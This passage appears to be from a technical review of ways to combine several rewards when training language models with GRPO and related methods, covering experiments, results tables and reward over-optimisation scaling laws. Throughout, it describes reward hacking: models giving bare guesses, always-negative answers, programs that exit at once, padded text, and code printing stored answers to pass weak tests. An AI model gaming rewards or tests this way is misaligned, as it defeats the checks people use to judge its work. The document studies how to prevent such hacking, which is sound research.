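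MO-GRPO therefore seems to limit a bad reward's influence without fixing the reward itself. For example, the English sentence scored 0.57 and 0.99, while the MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.69 and 0.40. The translation is also poor, since it says people work "from home work". In a group containing only copies of these two responses, GRPO would favour the English, with a total of 1.56 against 1.09. MO-GRPO would give every response an advantage of zero, because the normalised scores on the two axes would cancel out. It would correct the English answers only if other differences between responses favoured the right language. Such differences evidently had this effect in the Chinese test, where the share of wrong-language output fell below its starting level.

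The penalty is the better fix for a known fault, and it works with either method. But designers can add it only after they have thought of the exploit or seen it happen. They can use per-axis normalisation without knowing the exploit, which is the best argument for using it by default when the rewards' scales have no natural meaning.

### Following instructions at a given length

In the last MO-GRPO test, Qwen and Llama learned to follow general instructions. One reward came from RM-Mistral-7B, a learned model that tends to score long answers higher. The other was highest when the response was within 10 per cent of a reference answer's length.

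| Model | Before | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, learned reward | 5.55 | 5.81 | 6.24 | 5.51 |
| Qwen, length reward | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Llama, learned reward | 5.26 | 5.56 | 5.90 | 5.28 |
| Llama, length reward | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO gained on the learned reward and lost on length, while MO-GRPO kept both rewards close to their starting values by learning very little. Ichihara and colleagues argue that staying near the original model is optimal when two important rewards conflict. They may be right, but in that case skipping the training would have worked as well. The experiment had no separate judge, so it can't show whether GRPO's longer answers were better or worse.

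### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, using the format and correctness rewards described earlier. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. They repeated each run five times and tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
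|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Dr. GRPO's advantage | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GRPO improved both axes, so GDPO's lead here reflects better learning. The result comes from five runs, which makes it some of the stronger evidence for GDPO, but the results table gives only averages and the larger model's gain in format is small.

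Removing the division by the standard deviation caused the damage. Without it, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as under GRPO but never produced the right format. The division only changes how much each group counts, so unequal spreads within a group cannot explain the difference between GRPO with and without it.

Suppose four responses have the same correctness score and only one has the right format. That response's advantage is 1.73 under GRPO and 0.75 without the division by the standard deviation. If instead the formats are equal and one response scores 3 for correctness while the others score −3, its advantage is still 1.73 under GRPO but 4.5 without the division. Removing the division therefore gives prompts whose responses differ only in format much less weight relative to those whose responses differ in correctness. This is probably part of the reason for the failure,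 and it shows that GRPO's amplification of small differences can sometimes protect a minor reward.

### Mathematics with a length limit

In the maths test, correctness conflicts with the 4,000-token limit, and the two had equal weights. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the easier reward, length, reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall again and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving correctness and shortening its longest responses.

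The lasting damage was mostly on AIME, the hardest of the five test sets. Each cell gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

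GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all three models and also kept more responses within the length limit, so its advantage did not come from allowing longer answers. It avoided 94 per cent of GRPO's accuracy loss on the smallest model, 56 per cent on the 7B model and only 25 per cent on Qwen. All three models were still less accurate after training than before. Before training, most of their AIME answers were longer than 4,000 tokens, so some loss may be an acceptable trade-off for meeting the limit.

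On the other four test sets, GRPO did little damage for GDPO to prevent. Each method raised accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test set. Including AIME, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. The AIME figures are also based on 30 problems with 16 sampled answers each, so a gap of 2.9 points is about 14 answers out of 480. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for mathematics.

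Careful weighting closes part of the gap between GRPO and GDPO. Cutting the length weight to 0.25 for the 7B model raised GRPO's AIME accuracy to 53.3 per cent, slightly above GDPO's with equal weights. GRPO's average over all five test sets was 68.8 per cent, the same as GDPO's with equal weights. GRPO's answers exceeded the length limit more often (2.1 per cent against 0.2 on average), but few designers would mind such a small difference. The lower weight also improved GDPO, to 54.7 per cent on AIME and 69.3 on average, which left it 1.4 points ahead of GRPO on AIME and half a point ahead overall. Much of GDPO's larger lead at equal weights seems to come from a poor choice of weights for GRPO. Giving the length reward only for correct answers changes the results again.

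### Code with two and three rewards

For code, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. One reward was the share of test cases passed. The model earned the length reward only if its program passed every test. In a second pair of runs they added a third reward for code that runs without errors. The averages over the four benchmarks are:

| | Tests passed | Too long | Errors |
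|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Every run improved on all three measures, so this experiment again shows no single-axis hacking under GRPO. With two rewards, GDPO's programs passed more tests than GRPO's at about the same length. With three rewards, GDPO's programs no longer passed more tests, but they did better on length and errors.

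Adding the third reward raised GRPO's pass rate by one point and lowered GDPO's by 1.4 points. On the Taco benchmark, GDPO's fell from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent. One might expect this drop from a method that gives every reward equal weight, since the primary reward's share of the total influence falls from a half to a third. Both methods' pass rates are still far above the starting point, and these results too seem to come from single runs. But they don't support the idea that GDPO protects the main objective better as rewards accumulate.

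### Tests by other researchers

Some independent evidence on GDPO comes from the papers on rival methods described earlier, and it is especially useful because those researchers had no reason to favour GDPO. In their tests, GDPO beat GRPO by about two points at following instructions and at coding, but in the PRISM experiments one model lost as much accuracy on science questions under GDPO as under GRPO.

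*Two is better than one* isolates the effect of normalisation order more directly. Its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mathematics without access to correct answers. One reward was for giving the same final answer as other responses in the group (with a small bonus for format), and the other was for being certain about each token. Both can be hacked, because a model can be consistent or certain and still be wrong. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a good measure of the damage.

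The two runs differed only in whether they normalised each reward before adding or normalised the sum. With separate normalisation, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0 per cent and was still 67.2 per cent after 280 steps. With the sum normalised, it peaked at 69.4 per cent and fell to 46.5 per cent. The paper also measured how strongly each reward influenced the token probabilities. Without separate normalisation, the certainty reward had 10 to 20 times as much influence as the agreement reward. With it, the two had about equal influence.

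This is the clearest outside support for the unequal-spreads explanation. But it comes from one run of each kind, and no run used fixed weights to match the two scales, so it can't show that normalising within the group is better than choosing sensible weights in advance.

Separate normalisation was also not enough to keep training stable. Both runs penalised changes to the probabilities of the 2 per cent of tokens that did most to make the model's output less varied. Without that penalty, the GSM8K score of a model trained with separate normalisation fell from 56.6 per cent at step 240 to 1.1 per cent at step 260. Training on either reward alone collapsed earlier, so using two rewards delayed the failure. The 3-billion-parameter model did not collapse within 340 steps, but its accuracy on a harder set of maths problems fell from a peak of 64.6 per cent to 47.4 per cent.

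For the other outside test, reported in *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate images from written prompts. One reward, PickScore, predicts which image people will prefer and mainly captures how the image looks. The other measures faithfulness to the prompt by checking the image against a list of yes-or-no questions about the prompt's requirements. On the FLUX.1-dev model, training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1 per cent, and training on faithfulness alone lowered PickScore by 2.5 per cent. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5 per cent and PickScore by 3.5 per cent.

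That result alone is weak evidence about normalisation, because a plain sum would also have included both rewards. When Ban and colleagues compared GDPO with a plain sum, GDPO won 51.3 per cent of the time, as judged by Google's Gemini 3 Flash model. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would typically move such a figure by about 1.6 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable on this measure. People preferred the GDPO model in 64.1 per cent of 1,899 votes, but they were comparing it with the untrained model and models trained in other ways, none of which used the plain sum of the same two rewards.

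Changes to the faithfulness reward had larger effects. The full version gives no credit for the colour of a cat if there is no cat in the picture. A version without this rule won only 45.8 per cent of comparisons against the full one, and replacing the questions written for each prompt with a general list led to a 3.4-point drop. As with the wrong-language penalty in translation, improving what a reward measured had more effect than changing how the trainer combined it with the other reward.

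## Where has per-axis normalisation failed, and do gates do better?

Per-axis normalisation has failed where the easiest way to earn the auxiliary reward was to give up on the task. In most of the tests that favoured it, a single good response could earn all the rewards. A gate, which gives the auxiliary reward only when a response has earned the primary one, did much better where normalisation failed, but it needs a primary reward that designers can trust.

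### Rewards for short answers, negative answers and fast programs

Li and colleagues tested their theory of guesses and attempts by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Training ran for 500 steps, with no KL penalty and at most 512 tokens per response. Correctness was always the primary reward. In some runs the auxiliary reward was for answering in under 200 tokens, which is enough for some correct solutions. In others it was for a negative final answer, to imitate a faulty grader.

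The table gives the percentage of 1,498 test problems that each model solved at least once in four tries (pass@4).

| Training | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Plain sum, GRPO | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Plain sum, Dr. GRPO | 17.4 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 3.9 |
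| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Paid only for both | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Constrained | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Gate | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum. With the brevity reward, models of both sizes ended up giving bare nine-token answers. With the other auxiliary reward, almost every answer was negative. The 4B model's score of about 22 per cent under brevity may not be a real improvement on the untrained model's 7.6 per cent. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut off most of them before they reached an answer.

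The programming tests gave similar results. Li and colleagues kept only problems whose reference solution needs at least 10 milliseconds on a large input, leaving 3,741 for training and 185 for testing. They used one auxiliary reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs did, and another for running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did on the test problems.

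| Training (pass@4, %) | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Correctness only | 32.5 | 32.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Plain sum, GRPO | 9.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8 | 1.6 | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| Gate | 35.5 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

With the 3-millisecond reward, the models trained on the sum or with MO-GRPO mostly wrote programs that exit immediately. With the 60-millisecond reward, 20.8 per cent of the programs written by the 4B model trained with MO-GRPO were correct and faster than the reference solution, compared with 21.5 per cent under the gate and 16.4 per cent after training on correctness alone. A designer who wanted only fast correct programs would have lost little by using MO-GRPO, but one who also wanted slower correct programs would have lost a lot.

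The negative-answer reward did just as much damage to two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters. Under MO-GRPO, pass@4 fell from 81 to 10 per cent for the smaller model and from 87 to 8 per cent for the larger, while the gate raised it to about 94 per cent for both. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters also collapsed under the plain sum, but it matched correctness-only training for most of the run, so the collapse would not have appeared in a shorter one.

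Brevity on the Llama models was the least clear case. MO-GRPO collapsed to bare answers at both sizes, with accuracy between 26 and 29 per cent, whereas the plain sum kept the larger model's accuracy between 55 and 62 per cent. But Li and colleagues also ran a transformed version of the sum that gives exactly the same GRPO advantages when rewards are yes-or-no, and that run collapsed on the larger Llama. Some of these outcomes are therefore probably due to chance, so a gap between single runs is weak evidence about the methods and doesn't show that normalising made things worse.

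### One project's four failed runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a project log, reports another failure. The project trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. It rewarded the model for correctness, for grounding answers in the retrieved text, and for avoiding excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed actions. When these five rewards were combined in a weighted sum, average exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent at step 1,000, while the training score rose to about 0.50. Doubling the maximum response length did not prevent a later collapse.

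Verma then tried normalising each reward separately within the group. He calls the method GDPO, but his stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and is his own variant. None of the four runs beat his baseline:

- G1 normalised the five rewards and failed, with no best score on record.
- G2 used rewards for search strategy and crashed.
- G3 added a gate to those rewards and ran out of memory at about step 213.
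- G4, which scored marginal usefulness within a budget, had learned nothing by about step 250.

Two of these runs ended at least partly for engineering reasons, and the baseline also used a technique called Clip-Cov to stop the model's output from losing variety. The log is therefore weak evidence against per-axis normalisation.

His explanation is only partly convincing. He argues that correctness, grounding and cost move together, so separately normalised rewards give contradictory updates. But positive correlation between axes makes these rewards agree more. The contradiction could come from the penalties, since an agent that searches more to find the right answer scores worse on cost. His other suggestion, that the correctness signal was diluted, is more plausible. With five uncorrelated and equally weighted axes, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage.

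### Why these results differ from the favourable ones

The biggest difference is how often one response can earn both rewards. GDPO's maths test allowed 4,000 tokens. After training, nearly all responses met that limit, and the 7B model still solved half of the AIME problems. The brevity test by Li and colleagues allowed only 200 tokens. The 4B model trained on correctness alone averaged 310 tokens, and only 12 per cent of its responses were both correct and short enough. The negative-answer and 3-millisecond rewards were designed to conflict almost completely with correctness.

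This fits the three-action model, in which MO-GRPO could fail to protect attempts that succeeded 75 per cent of the time or less. The 4B model trained on correctness alone was right on 50 per cent of its attempts, well within that range.

Results from Yuan and colleagues fit the same explanation. They trained models on maths with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Responses of up to 2,800 tokens got full marks for length, so a correct response could usually earn all three rewards. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 55.9 per cent to 37.5 per cent under GRPO, but only to 52.5 per cent under GDPO. These rewards were yes-or-no or close to it, as in the tests where MO-GRPO collapsed, so the kind of score can't explain why MO-GRPO collapsed and GDPO didn't.

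The effect of normalising also depends on how much the rewards differ in scale. In the translation tests, the readability score varied several times as much as the quality score, and normalising removed this imbalance. Two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards start with little imbalance, so normalising has little to correct.

Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO but not GDPO. With equal weights, GDPO's extra step multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so GDPO would probably have collapsed too. Nobody has shown this on their tasks.

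### How a gate removes the incentive

The method that Li and colleagues propose is Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). One reward serves as the *anchor*, and the others count only if the response earns it. With anchor $R_P$ and auxiliary rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots$, the combined reward is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2+\dots}{1+\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots}$$

where each $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus. Their experiments used $\lambda=1$. With correctness as the anchor and brevity as the only other reward, the rules compare as follows:

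| Rule | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Paid only for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gate gives a wrong answer zero reward, however short it is. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so a wrong answer can never have a positive advantage. This matters most on hard prompts, where a group may contain no correct response. With a weighted sum, GRPO would then strongly reinforce a brief guess, however small the weight on brevity, whereas with the gate all the rewards are zero and the group has no effect.

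In the earlier worked example, the gated reward averages 0.10 for a guess and 0.505 for an attempt, so the policy no longer gains by guessing. Li and colleagues prove that, with the gated reward, GRPO's averaged updates in their three-action model lead to attempts from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$. The proof assumes that attempts sometimes succeed and that not every response earns both rewards.

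Gating also removes the conflict between axes that can cause harm when their spreads are unequal. If a share $p$ of responses is correct and a share $b$ is both correct and brief, the covariance between correctness and the gated brevity reward is $b-pb=b(1-p)$. This is never negative, so with these two axes, the responses that GRPO favours can't on average score below the group mean on either axis, whatever the spreads.

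The gate reduced accuracy somewhat. On the 4B model with the brevity reward, it reached 58.1 per cent pass@4, compared with 22.0 for the plain sum and 63.4 for correctness alone. Its responses were 44 per cent shorter than with correctness alone, but single-try accuracy fell from 50.3 to 43.8 per cent. The loss was larger on the Llama models, from 76.6 per cent to 65.7 and 62.7. The constrained method also stayed above 60 per cent on both.

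Gated training also made wrong answers shorter. About 8 per cent of the 4B model's responses were short and wrong after correctness-only training, compared with 37 per cent after gated training, even though the gate did not reward them. The model had probably learned to be brief in general from the problems it could solve. Most of these responses replaced long wrong ones, which saves tokens, but the brevity may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Changing $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 4 on the smaller model made little difference. Single-try accuracy stayed between 25 and 28 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for correctness alone.

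The gate also worked when Li and colleagues combined three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. With a plain sum, the 4B model learned to be brief and then to answer with negative numbers, so its accuracy was 1.8 per cent. With the gate, accuracy was 45.2 per cent and the share of negative answers stayed at about 4 per cent.

### A similar gate in GDPO's maths test

Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers. On AIME, the 7B model then scored 57.7 per cent with GDPO and 53.3 per cent with GRPO, compared with 55.4 per cent before training. With the ordinary length reward, it had scored 53.1 per cent with GDPO and 50.2 per cent with GRPO. Restricting the reward raised the scores but also led to more overlong answers.

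The GRPO run amounts to an independent test of TAG's reward, because the two rewards differ only by a factor of two, which GRPO's normalisation removes. Adding a correctness reward to a length reward that depends on correctness gives 0, 0, 1 and 2 for the four outcomes in the table above, twice TAG's values. The gate helped, but it did not restore the model's original accuracy, and lowering the weight on the ordinary length reward had helped GRPO just as much.

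With the gate, GDPO did better than GRPO, so gating and per-axis normalisation may work well together. Once gating has removed the conflict between the rewards, normalising can balance them without giving credit for short wrong answers. The evidence is still thin, because the gap of 4.4 points on AIME is only about 21 answers.

### Choosing the primary reward by policy drift

Designers may not know which reward deserves priority, so TAG includes a procedure for choosing the anchor. It trains the same starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each trained model has moved. The reward that moved the model least becomes the anchor. TAG then discards the trial models and begins joint training from the original model.

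The measure of movement for reward $k$ is a KL divergence per token:

$$\text{drift}_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\log\pi_k(y)-\log\pi_0(y)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\text{length of }y\right]}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_k$ is the one trained on reward $k$ alone. The responses $y$ come from the trained model, so they will include any strange new behaviour it has adopted, such as always giving the same negative answer. The starting model gives that behaviour a tiny probability, which makes the drift large. Sampling from the starting model would miss it. If the trained model shows a new behaviour 5 per cent of the time and is otherwise unchanged, the divergence measured on the starting model's samples is at most 0.051, however strange the behaviour is.

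Correctness had the smaller drift in all eight comparisons on Qwen models. On the 1.7B model, drift was 3.47 for the brevity reward and 0.29 for correctness. The closest result was on the 4B model, where drift was 1.46 for negative answers and 0.52 for correctness. However, the correctness run paired with brevity on the same model drifted by 1.01. The measure can apparently vary by a factor of two for what looks like the same reward, which makes the 4B margin less reliable.

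The procedure also measures how unusual a behaviour is rather than whether the reward can be trusted. In the three-action model, training on one reward until the policy always takes the matching action produces a drift of $-\log\pi_0(a)$, where $a$ is that action. If the starting model guesses 30 per cent of the time and attempts the problem 10 per cent of the time, the drift is 1.20 for brevity and 2.30 for correctness, so the procedure selects brevity. It could select a reward for politeness in the same way if the model is already polite.

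**The wrong anchor encourages reward hacking instead of preventing it.** With brevity as the anchor, a long correct solution earns nothing and a short wrong answer earns 0.5. Guessing then has the higher expected reward whenever some attempts are not brief, even if attempts always succeed. This is worse than the plain sum, which still rewards a correct solution when it is long. When designers already know that correctness comes first, they should make it the anchor directly and skip the trial run for each reward.

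### Flawed, rare or graded primary rewards

A gate can't fix a faulty primary reward. Suppose a program passes weak unit tests by printing stored answers. It will probably run faster than a genuine solution, so a gated speed bonus doubles its reward, while the genuine solution may get no bonus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

The gate also gives a model little to learn from if it almost never succeeds. At a 5 per cent success rate, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response, and under the gate those groups contribute nothing to training. The maths models started with single-try accuracy of only 5 to 7 per cent and still learned, probably because some problems were much easier than others. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing, which is a particular problem when the auxiliary reward teaches something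 the model needs in order to succeed, as when a grader can only mark answers in the right format. Rewarding format separately at the start would help, but it would bring back some of the incentive that the gate removes.

TAG's guarantee also assumes a yes-or-no primary reward. Suppose correctness runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. A brief response that is half right then earns $0.5\times1=0.5$, the same as a fully correct long one. A brief response that is more than half right would earn more, so a model could again gain reward by trading correctness for brevity. A designer could set a threshold for correctness, but then the gate doesn't count partial progress below it.

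Some goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, have no natural order. With helpfulness as the anchor, a helpful but dangerous answer earns 0.5 and a safe refusal earns nothing. With harmlessness as the anchor, the refusal earns 0.5, so a model that has difficulty producing answers that are both safe and helpful could learn to refuse instead. Neither ordering matches what most designers want. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary rewards, or none, to future work.

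### Lexicographic and constrained rules

*Lexicographic* priority means maximising the primary reward, then using the auxiliary reward only to choose between policies that tie on the primary. TAG is more flexible because it allows some loss of primary reward in exchange for auxiliary reward. With $\lambda=1$, the gated reward averages 0.39 for the 4B model trained with the gate and 0.31 for the one trained on correctness alone, because the gated model produces many more responses that are both correct and brief. A lexicographic rule would choose the correctness-only model for its higher accuracy. This rule is too strict for most uses, since even a tiny loss of accuracy would outweigh any saving in length.

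Ranking individual responses lexicographically would not prevent hacking under GRPO. Responses that are both correct and brief would rank first, followed by those that are only correct, only brief, and neither. Rewards that follow this order still score a brief wrong answer above a long wrong one. In a group with no correct response, GRPO turns that difference into a full-sized advantage, however small it is. The gate avoids this by giving both kinds of wrong answer the same reward.

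A *constrained* rule instead maximises one reward while keeping another above a chosen level. Li and colleagues adapted one from earlier work on training with human preferences. It maximises correctness while requiring at least half of responses to earn the auxiliary reward:

$$R=R_P+\nu R_A,\qquad \nu\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \nu+0.05\,(0.5-\bar R_A)\bigr)$$

The auxiliary weight $\nu$ starts at 0.5, rises while the average auxiliary reward $\bar R_A$ is below 0.5, and falls once that average is above 0.5. The auxiliary behaviour took over while $\nu$ was still high. The weight then fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the Qwen models did not recover. By then almost every response was a bare guess, so a group rarely contained a real attempt to reinforce.

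This constraint protects the auxiliary reward. A minimum for correctness would be closer to what the designers need, and it would at least take effect when accuracy fell. It could still fail in the same way if it took effect too late. Li and colleagues did not test a constraint of this kind.

The final scores also show that some of the other rules got stuck at policies that scored lower on their own reward than the gated model. The 4B model trained on 0.9 correctness and 0.1 brevity averaged 0.28 on that reward, while the gated model would have averaged 0.46. The model rewarded only for responses with both properties produced them 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for the gated model. A reward can therefore rank the right policy higher and still fail if training reaches an easier policy first. The gate avoids this because it gives credit for correct solutions even when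 they are long, and none for wrong answers. Under the plain sum, by contrast, the guessing model did score higher than the gated one (1.21 against 1.14).

### Adjusting the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no fixed order. Besides the maths run in which accuracy fell while the total reward rose, they describe a milder case in question answering with citations. A model cited a document containing the name it needed, but then described a government department without giving the name.

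Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps a running average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each reward, and sets the weights of $K$ rewards by

$$w_i=K\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_jS_jV_jP_j}$$

In the maths runs, the three factors were

$$S_i=s\bigl(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\bigr),\quad V_i=1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+0.001},\quad P_i=s(-5\Delta_i)$$

where $s(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the running averages, and $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in $\mu_i$. A reward therefore gets more weight if it is lower than the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or is falling. With accuracy at 0.09, format and length at 0.94 each, and no recent change, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.87 and the others 0.06 each. A correct answer would then be worth far more than a short, well-formatted wrong one.

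On AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 26.0 per cent before training, 6.8 with fixed equal weights and 32.0 with AMRP. Doubling the fixed weight on accuracy relative to the other two rewards gave only 12.2. Over three maths benchmarks, the best of the twelve AMRP settings that Yuan and colleagues report averaged 60.7 per cent. The other eleven averaged 57.4, and two of them scored below the untrained model's 55.9. All twelve were far above the 37.5 of fixed equal weights, so AMRP seems to prevent the drop seen with those weights more reliably than it improves on the untrained model.

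Fixed equal weights gave 54.3 per cent accuracy with PPO, which uses a learned baseline instead of comparing responses within a group. Adding the rewards therefore hurt accuracy much less without GRPO's group normalisation, though the PPO model scored much lower on format and length (53 and 56, against 94 for both under GRPO).

In the citation task, fixed weights lowered correctness on one of two datasets for both models, and AMRP raised it. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness on that dataset was 21.7 before training, 14.8 after training with fixed weights, and 65.3 after training with AMRP. The AMRP gain is somewhat suspect because the same automatic score was used as the training reward, so the model may have learned to satisfy the checker. On open-ended tasks, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, fixed weights caused no visible harm and AMRP added about half a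 point.

AMRP gives lagging rewards more weight, which is a weakness that a gate with the right anchor does not have. In the negative-answer test, the untrained 4B model was correct 4.9 per cent of the time and gave a negative answer 0.5 per cent of the time. At those rates, AMRP's formula would initially give the negative-answer reward nearly three times the weight of correctness (1.48 against 0.52). Designers can set a preference for correctness in advance, which AMRP multiplies into the weights, but then they still have to decide which reward matters most.

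## Does balancing the rewards prevent over-optimisation of flawed reward models?

Balancing the rewards penalises an exploit only if it lowers some other measured score. If every score has the same flaw, all of them can rise while the responses get worse. Suppose one learned model scores helpfulness and another scores accuracy, and both add a point for padding. A plain answer deserves 3 on both axes and gets 3. A padded answer deserves 2.5 on both and gets 3.5. The padded answer is a Pareto improvement on the measured scores despite being worse on both axes, so GRPO, MO-GRPO and GDPO would all favour it. The gradient methods would too, because both scores rank it higher.

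A learned score is the sum of the true quality and the reward model's error, so the earlier condition for unequal spreads also applies within a single score. If the error has twice the spread of the quality among the sampled responses, a small update that raises the score lowers true quality whenever the correlation between error and quality is below −0.5. Normalising each axis cannot correct this, because the trainer receives only the sum of quality and error.

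### Over-optimisation curves

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises such a model too hard. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

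They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

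The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy model. By these formulas, the gain from best-of-$n$ falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it also held in a test up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger proxy models and more data raised the gold score, but the proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

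Random error alone does not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy. When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, it rises half as fast. The gold score can fall only if the errors take some other form, for example if they tend to be largest on bad responses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

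Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their model limits the gain in true reward to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so extra data helps less and less. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

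Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square-root-logarithmic curve fitted well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992). The researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy. The gold model supplied every label, with random noise added in some runs, so the experiments don't cover systematic bias in human annotators' preferences.

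### Limits on each reward

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed an early defence for composite rewards in 2023, using constrained RLHF. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method. The adapted method first trains trial policies to maximise the reward without a KL penalty, and plots their scores against a gold model. This gives a *proxy point*, the value at which training should stop pushing the reward up. The main training run then treats the proxy point as a constraint. A common way to enforce the constraint is to give the reward an adjustable weight that falls as the reward approaches the proxy point.

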